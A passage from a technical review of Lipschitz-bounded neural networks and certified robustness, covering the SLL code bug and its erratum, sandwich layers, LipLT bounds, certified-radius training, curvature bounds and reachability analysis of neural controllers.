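SLL's published results were better than those of AOL, CPL and the orthogonal layers, but the code did not implement the formula exactly. To avoid dividing by zero, it used qj/(qi + 10⁻⁶) instead of qj/qi. The difference is negligible when the q are much larger than 10⁻⁶. But the correct formula depends only on their ratios, so nothing in it prevents all of them from becoming tiny together. If both q in the example equal 10⁻⁶, the code returns T = diag(1, 1.5) instead of diag(2, 3). Where both ReLUs are active, the layer is linear, and with this T it stretches some differences between inputs to three times their length.

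Kai Hu and colleagues found the problem while working on their 2023 paper, *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*. In an October 2023 erratum, Araujo and colleagues replaced each q with its exponential, which removes the need for the constant, and repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for four radii.

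| Model | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL Small, published | 62.6 | 53.8 | 45.3 | 20.4 |
| SLL Small, corrected | 62.8 | 53.7 | 45.2 | 19.4 |
| SLL X-Large, published | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| SLL X-Large, corrected | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 20.6 |
| AOL Large | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |

SLL keeps its lead over AOL only at the smallest radius. The Small model's results hardly changed, so most of the apparent benefit of size came from the bug. At radius 108/255, going from Small to X-Large had seemed to add 6 points but adds 2. On CIFAR-100, the corrected X-Large model still beats AOL at every radius, for instance by 36.7% to 33.7% at 36/255. The erratum contains no new figures for Tiny-ImageNet.

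Even the corrected figures allow only a rough comparison of layers, because the training loss matters as much as the layer does. The loss includes an offset that encourages larger gaps between scores. In experiments with the faulty code, doubling this offset from √2 to 2√2 raised the X-Large model's certified accuracy at radius 1 from 16.3% to 29.6% and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 75.3% to 71.6%.

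### Building in the condition for the whole network

A stack of SLL layers is 1-Lipschitz because each layer is 1-Lipschitz, but this argument has the same weakness as the norm product. In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester of the University of Sydney instead designed networks that satisfy the LipSDP condition for all layers at once by construction.

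The LipSDP condition for a bound γ can be written as the requirement that a matrix H has no negative eigenvalue. The first and last diagonal blocks of H are γI, and the blocks between them are twice the multipliers of each hidden layer. The blocks next to the diagonal contain the weights, which for hidden layers are multiplied by that layer's multipliers. No matrix of the form PPᵀ has a negative eigenvalue, so one can choose P, compute H = PPᵀ and obtain the weights from H, instead of choosing weights and testing H.

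For the example network with γ = 1 and all multipliers equal to 1, H has the rows (1, 1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0, 1), (1, 0, 2, −1) and (0, 1, −1, 1). Multiplying out PPᵀ, where P has the rows (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1), gives H, which proves the bound of 1.

P must be chosen so that H has zeros wherever two layers are not neighbours. The diagonal blocks of H must also be diagonal matrices, because LipSDP is valid only for diagonal multipliers. The first condition holds if P has nonzero blocks only on its diagonal and just below it. To meet the second, Wang and Manchester write the two blocks of P that belong to a hidden layer as ΨA and −ΨB, where Ψ is diagonal and positive. The layer's block of H is then Ψ(AAᵀ + BBᵀ)Ψ, which is diagonal if AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

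The Cayley transform produces matrices A and B with this property from two unrestricted matrices X and Y. With Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY, it sets

Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z) and Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

For a single neuron with a single input, X cancels and Y is a number y. The formulas reduce to A = (1 − y²)/(1 + y²) and B = −2y/(1 + y²), so the point (A, B) lies on the unit circle for every y. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore change X, Y, Ψ and the biases freely without violating the bound.

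The result can also be arranged as a sequence of separate layers, which Wang and Manchester call sandwich layers:

h(x) = √2 AᵀΨσ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b).

Each sandwich layer is 1-Lipschitz. Multiplying the network's input and output by √γ gives a bound of γ. Apart from its output bias, the example network is a sandwich layer with Ψ = I. Its input weights (−1, −1) are √2 times the unit vector B, and its output weights (−1, 1) are √2 times a unit vector orthogonal to B. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so a design that capped each norm at 1 would exclude this network, although its Lipschitz constant is below 1.

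Their main theorem is that this construction yields exactly the networks that satisfy LipSDP with positive diagonal multipliers. To show that every network built this way satisfies the condition, the proof splits H into overlapping blocks, much as Chordal-LipSDP does. To show the converse, it starts from weights and multipliers that satisfy the condition and recovers Ψ, A and B one layer at a time. Revay and colleagues had already found a direct parameterization for equilibrium networks, a more general class, but it did not use the pattern of zeros in H and so did not scale to large networks.

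Wang and Manchester tested how much of an allowed Lipschitz bound each kind of layer can use. They trained networks with about 130,000 parameters to fit a square wave, whose jumps call for the steepest slope available, and then searched for the steepest slope in each trained network. With a limit of 10, the sandwich network reached 94.0% of the limit, SLL 67.9%, orthogonal layers 64.5% and AOL 47.9%. With a limit of 1, SLL and sandwich layers both reached 99.9%. The norm product of that sandwich network was 65.9, so using it as the bound would have overestimated the steepest slope by a factor of more than 60. These percentages depend on how well training went as well as on what each layer can represent.

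The advantage on images is smaller. On Tiny-ImageNet, a sandwich network with 39 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 24.7% at radius 36/255, against 23.0% for an SLL network with 1.1 billion. Araujo and colleagues report the 23.0% for their second-largest model and 23.2% for the largest. These SLL figures predate the erratum, but the correction would probably not reverse the order, because on the two CIFAR sets it lowered the X-Large model's results or left them almost unchanged. The networks also differ in architecture, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction in parameters comes from the layer. On CIFAR-100, a sandwich network with 26 million parameters reached 35.3%, about level with the corrected small SLL model (34.8%, 41 million) and below the largest (36.7%, 236 million).

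### Where these layers stand in 2025 and 2026

Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, extended SLL to residual blocks with several hidden layers. The connection that carries a block's input past those layers adds entries in the corners of the LipSDP matrix, so the pattern of neighbouring blocks no longer holds. Juston and colleagues eliminate the layers one after another, as ECLipsE does, and choose the weights so that every step leaves a matrix without negative eigenvalues.

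They describe the construction as fully expressive, meaning that it reaches every network the semidefinite program would accept. But their derivation sets all multipliers to 1, which excludes many admissible weights. With ReLU, this excludes no functions. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the multiplier required, so any positive multiplier can become 1. With tanh, this rescaling changes the function, so the restriction excludes some functions too.

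Juston and colleagues compared six designs on 121 data sets from a public repository, mostly small tables of measurements. Their residual network had 3 to 13% higher accuracy than SLL, but sandwich layers ranked first at every certified radius. At a radius of 72/255, mean certified accuracy was 55.9% for sandwich layers and 52.9% for their residual network. A version without residual connections had the highest ordinary accuracy, 72.2%, but its certified accuracy at that radius was 42.9%. This version starts from the same kind of condition as the sandwich network, so the choice of parameters evidently affects which network training produces, as well as which networks it can reach. They did not test on CIFAR or Tiny-ImageNet because the convolutional version was too computationally demanding.

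Much of the field uses simpler bounds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of Lipschitz-bounded networks, lists ten layer constructions. Only CPL, SLL and sandwich layers include the activation in the argument for the bound. The other seven limit the norm of each weight matrix to 1 and rely on the activation not to enlarge distances, which gives the norm product bound with every factor at 1 or below. One of the seven, BRO, makes a matrix orthogonal by turning it into a reflection. LipNeXt, which the tutorial treats separately, replaces convolutions with shifts of the image and uses an optimiser that keeps the matrices orthogonal at every training step. Neither BRO nor LipNeXt needs LipSDP's condition.

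Simpler layers can make up for a looser argument by needing less computation. After training, many of them can store a finished weight matrix and run as fast as an ordinary network. This leaves more computing power for size and training data, the two ingredients in the subtitle of Hu and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Capacity and Data*. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the constructions because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and the radius to be certified. The certified accuracies from 2023 are therefore evidence of how those layers compared with one another, not current records.

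Neither approach carries over directly to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so the slope has no upper limit and therefore no finite Lipschitz constant exists. Researchers have built modified versions with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

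## Fazlyab's later bounds that avoid semidefinite programming

At Johns Hopkins University, Fazlyab and a new group of co-authors have developed bounds that need no semidefinite program. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, wrote that solving LipSDP and enforcing it during training can be challenging even for small networks. In their view, splitting the matrix as Chordal-LipSDP does still leaves it unsuitable for training. (They restate LipSDP with a diagonal T, the valid form.)

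Training changes a network's weights many thousands of times, and a method that penalises a Lipschitz bound has to recompute the bound and its gradient with respect to every weight after each change. The norm product is differentiable and takes little compute, but it is loose, so reducing it restricts the network more than necessary. Fazlyab and colleagues wanted a tighter bound that took a similar amount of compute. They called it LipLT, after loop transformation, a control theory technique that separates a linear part from a nonlinear function.

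### Half a linear function plus a remainder

ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. The first part is linear, and the second never changes by more than half the change in z. The same split works for any activation φ with slopes between 0 and 1, because the remainder ψ(z) = φ(z) − z/2 has slopes between −1/2 and 1/2. Without its biases, which cancel in differences, a network with one hidden layer becomes

f(x) = ½W1W0x + W1ψ(W0x).

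Bounding the two parts separately gives

L ≤ ½‖W1W0‖ + ½‖W1‖‖W0‖.

This bound never exceeds the norm product, since ‖W1W0‖ is at most ‖W1‖‖W0‖. Fazlyab and colleagues also proved that subtracting any other multiple of z would not lower the bound for a network like this one.

On the example network, W1W0 is zero and the norm product is 2, so LipLT gives a bound of 1, the same as LipSDP. ECLipsE-Fast, which also needs no solver, gives 1.41. But the example is LipLT's best case, because with one hidden layer its bound is never less than half the norm product.

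LipSDP can give a tighter bound than LipLT because it has a multiplier for each neuron, whereas LipLT bounds a whole layer's remainder with a single pair of norms. An example is a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two outputs, where W0 = diag(10, 1) and W1 = diag(1, 10). Each output depends on only one input, with a slope of at most 10. LipSDP-Neuron returns exactly 10, LipLT gives 55, and the norm product is 100.

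Fazlyab and colleagues recover some of this accuracy by replacing the second term with ½‖W0ᵀTW0‖^(1/2), where T is any diagonal matrix for which T − W1ᵀW1 has no negative eigenvalue. In this example, the AOL formula gives T = diag(1, 100), and the refined bound is 10. They used the simpler version in their experiments.

### The recursion for deep networks

In a deeper network, LipLT splits every activation in this way. Let mk be the bound on the map from the input to the values that come out of weight matrix Wk. Then m0 = ‖W0‖, and for slopes between 0 and 1

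mk = 2⁻ᵏ‖Wk···W0‖ + Σ 2^(−(k−i+1)) ‖Wk···Wi‖ mi−1,

where i runs from 1 to k. The first term follows the linear halves all the way through. Each term in the sum covers the remainder that enters just before Wi and then passes only through linear halves.

With two hidden layers, this works out to

¼(‖W2W1W0‖ + ‖W2W1‖‖W0‖ + ‖W2‖‖W1W0‖ + ‖W2‖‖W1‖‖W0‖).

LipLT is an average over all the ways of cutting the product of the weight matrices into consecutive pieces. Each way contributes the product of the norms of its pieces. Cutting everywhere gives the norm product, which is the largest contribution. With k hidden layers there are 2ᵏ ways to cut, so LipLT lies between the norm product divided by 2ᵏ and the norm product itself. Combettes and Pesquet had published this average in 2020, as Fazlyab and colleagues acknowledge. The recursion gives the same number without listing all 2ᵏ products.

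For a network with ten hidden layers, LipLT requires 66 matrix norms and the norm product requires 11. Fazlyab and colleagues estimate these norms without multiplying the matrices out. They use power iteration, which repeatedly sends a vector forward through the matrices and back through their transposes until it lines up with the direction that the product stretches most. A GPU can process the vectors for all the norms together, and the measured time grew roughly linearly with depth for networks of up to 15 layers. Power iteration approaches a norm from below, so the result is a guaranteed bound only once the iteration has converged. During training, Fazlyab and colleagues ran five or ten iterations per step, starting from the vectors saved at the previous step.

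### Training for a larger certified radius

Many researchers build certified networks by stacking 1-Lipschitz layers. Fazlyab and colleagues object that a layer's true Lipschitz constant can be below 1, so a deep stack may shrink differences between inputs too much. They leave the layers unrestricted and use a training objective that favors keeping each training input far from the decision boundary.

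Suppose an input belongs to class y, and zy and zi are the scores of class y and some rival class i. If Lyi is a Lipschitz bound for the difference zy − zi, the prediction cannot change within the radius

min over i of (zy − zi)/Lyi.

The 2019 certificate used √2 times the bound for the whole network in place of every Lyi. A separate bound for each pair of classes can only improve the certificate, and it takes fairly little computation because the pairs share all of the recursion except the last weight matrix. On their network for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, √2 times the norm product was 2,760 and √2 times the LipLT bound was 420, while the LipLT bound for a pair of classes averaged 64.

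Their method, certified radius maximization (CRM), minimises the usual classification loss minus λ times a smoothed version of this radius. The radius term applies only to correctly classified inputs whose radius is below a chosen threshold, so training does not keep increasing the radius of inputs that are already safe. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent. GloRo trains with the norm product, and Local-Lip with Lipschitz bounds computed around each input.

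| Method | MNIST, radius 1.58 | CIFAR-10, radius 36/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 50.1 | 58.4 | 22.4 |
| Local-Lip, best variant | 55.8 | 60.7 | 23.4 |
| SLL Small | – | 62.6 | 19.5 |
| AOL Medium | – | 63.8 | – |
| CRM | 63.4 | 64.2 | 18.0 |

The MNIST result is a clear improvement, with ordinary accuracy unchanged at 96.3%. On CIFAR-10, CRM has the highest figure in the comparison, with a much smaller network than the SLL and AOL ones. But the comparison omits the largest SLL model, which reaches 64.8% even after its correction. Fazlyab and colleagues describe their Tiny-ImageNet result as on par with the state of the art, but this seems inconsistent with the figures, 18.0% against 23.4%. Ordinary accuracy there was also low, at 24.0% against 36.9% for the best Local-Lip variant. The 200 classes form 19,900 pairs, so they used LipLT only up to the last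 layer and multiplied by the norm of what remained, which may explain part of the shortfall.

In an ablation on CIFAR-10, replacing LipLT with the norm product lowered certified accuracy from 64.2% to 54.7%, while replacing the pairwise bounds with a single bound for the whole network lowered it only to 63.2%. Each figure comes from one random seed, but the first difference is large. For the network trained with the norm product, LipLT and the norm product gave nearly the same bound. Evidently the network had adapted to make the penalised bound tight, and this reduced its ordinary accuracy from 74.8% to 62.3%.

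Fazlyab and colleagues list three limitations. Their Lipschitz bounds are global and can therefore be conservative, the pairwise bounds take a lot of computation for very deep networks or many classes, and several settings need tuning by hand. The results can depend heavily on this tuning. On CIFAR-10, λ = 15 gave the 64.2%, but λ = 5 gave 82.9% ordinary accuracy and no certified accuracy.

### An independent comparison

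Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, compared LipLT with semidefinite programs, including their own GLipSDP. GLipSDP treats the layers of a network as successive time steps of a dynamical system. For fully connected networks, this gives the same layer-by-layer split as Chordal-LipSDP. GLipSDP also handles convolutions without writing them out as large weight matrices, though with some loss of accuracy.

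Pauli and colleagues first generated random networks with 32 neurons per layer and 2, 4 or 8 layers, and scaled the weights so that the norm product was always 1. LipSDP and GLipSDP gave identical bounds, LipLT's were higher, and all of them fell further below the norm product as depth increased. In tests with up to 64 layers, LipSDP was faster than GLipSDP up to about 8 layers and slower beyond that. Grouping layers made GLipSDP faster still, and for a network of 32 layers with 32 neurons each, it was fastest with one constraint for every four layers. They did not time LipLT in this experiment.

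LipLT can give a tighter bound than GLipSDP when a network is too large for the semidefinite program to be solved whole. On two convolutional classifiers, GLipSDP ran out of memory on a laptop with 32 GB, so it was applied to pieces of each network and the resulting bounds were multiplied. For a digit classifier with seven layers, this took about four hours and gave 22.2, against 26.0 for LipLT and 55.2 for the norm product. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight layers, it took seven and a half hours and gave 1,273, while LipLT gave 787 and the norm product 2,057. Cutting the network loosens GLipSDP's bound, whereas LipLT still uses matrix products that span the whole network. Even so, 787 may be a large overestimate, since the empirical lower bound for that classifier was only 31.

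LipLT also does not cover pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values in an image, so it gave no result for the classic network LeNet-5, which contains them. Recent work on control systems has stayed closer to LipSDP. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews ECLipsE, ECLipsE-Fast and EP-LipSDP as the basis for its stability tests.

### From slopes to curvature

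A Lipschitz certificate is computed as if the network could be at its steepest right next to the input. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the actual slope at the input and bound how quickly it can change. Their curvature constant, which is the Lipschitz constant of the network's derivative, requires a smooth activation such as tanh, so it can't be used with ReLU.

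Let m be the gap between the top score and a rival's, g the norm of the gap's gradient at the input, and c a bound on the gap's curvature constant. The rival cannot catch up within the radius

(√(g² + 2cm) − g)/c.

Suppose the sign of the example network's output decides between two classes. Entesari and colleagues' formula for a single layer bounds the second derivative by c = 1.54, while its true maximum is 1.28. At x = 0 the network is flat (g = 0) and m = 1.02. The curvature certificate gives a radius of 1.15, compared with 1.02 from the Lipschitz bound of 1 and a true distance to the boundary of 1.53. At x = 1 the network is close to its steepest (g = 0.93) and m = 0.46. The curvature certificate is then 0.38, worse than the Lipschitz certificate of 0.46.

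For deeper networks, Entesari and colleagues build up the curvature bound one layer at a time. If h applies g first and then f, the slope of h can change because the slope of g changes or because f receives a different input. This gives

curvature(h) ≤ curvature(g)·Lf + curvature(f)·Lg²,

where Lf and Lg are Lipschitz bounds, which LipLT supplies. Errors in these bounds carry over into the curvature, and Lg enters squared.

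Penalising this bound during training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. With six convolutional and two fully connected layers, it reached 49.5% at radius 36/255, compared with 36.3% for CRM. But CRM had reached 64.2% in 2023 with ReLU and the same layout, so the curvature method's advantage here holds only among weaker networks. This is probably partly because it needs smooth activations. Adding the penalty to a small SLL network raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 26.5% to 31.6% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.2% to 53.2%.

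Curvature bounds can also prove that an attack exists. For one CIFAR-10 network, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.2% of test images as safe at radius 36/255 and proved that 645 of the 10,000 could be misclassified within it. This places the network's true robust accuracy between 47.2% and 49.7%. They leave tighter curvature bounds for deeper networks to future work.

### Local slopes, and a case where LipSDP is faster

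In *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) address the first limitation on the 2023 list with a local version of LipLT. Like ECLipsE-Gen-Local, it uses the slope limits α and β that hold for each neuron within a given region of inputs. The method subtracts a linear term from each activation, and the slope of that term can be chosen. For the example network with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, choosing the midpoint of the two limits gives the exact local Lipschitz constant, 0.606, as the LipSDP condition did.

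When neurons have different limits, however, subtracting the midpoint can give a worse bound than subtracting nothing. In one two-neuron case, Sharifi and Fazlyab obtained 6.56 with the midpoint and 6.22 without subtraction. They therefore subtract β/2, which never makes the bound worse and gives 6.09 in that case. On the example network, this safer choice gives only 0.786. Computing both bounds and keeping the smaller would take little extra computation.

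They use local LipLT and curvature bounds to find which outputs a network can produce from a region of inputs. If the network controls a machine, this shows whether the machine could reach an unsafe state. The algorithm splits the region into smaller and smaller boxes until its upper and lower bounds nearly meet, so tighter bounds mean fewer boxes. They tested it on two controllers, one for a double integrator (a simple system with position and velocity) and one for a quadrotor drone that has to avoid obstacles.

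| Lipschitz method | Boxes, double integrator | Total time | Boxes, quadrotor | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 2,400 | 0.94 s | 1.67 million | 711 s |
| LipLT | 670 | 0.53 s | 0.93 million | 375 s |
| LipSDP | 630 | 1.36 s | 0.46 million | 181 s |

Sharifi and Fazlyab write that the computation LipSDP requires limits its use on larger networks, and that LipLT scales better, though its bounds may be looser. They add that LipLT's lower overhead can make the whole analysis faster. This was true for the double integrator, where computing the LipSDP bounds took 0.8 of the 1.36 seconds. For the quadrotor, LipSDP took 7.4 seconds to compute its bounds but halved the total time, because the search needed only half as many boxes. Both controllers have at most 64 hidden neurons, so LipSDP is still practical for them, and in a long search it can save more time than its bounds take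 to compute.
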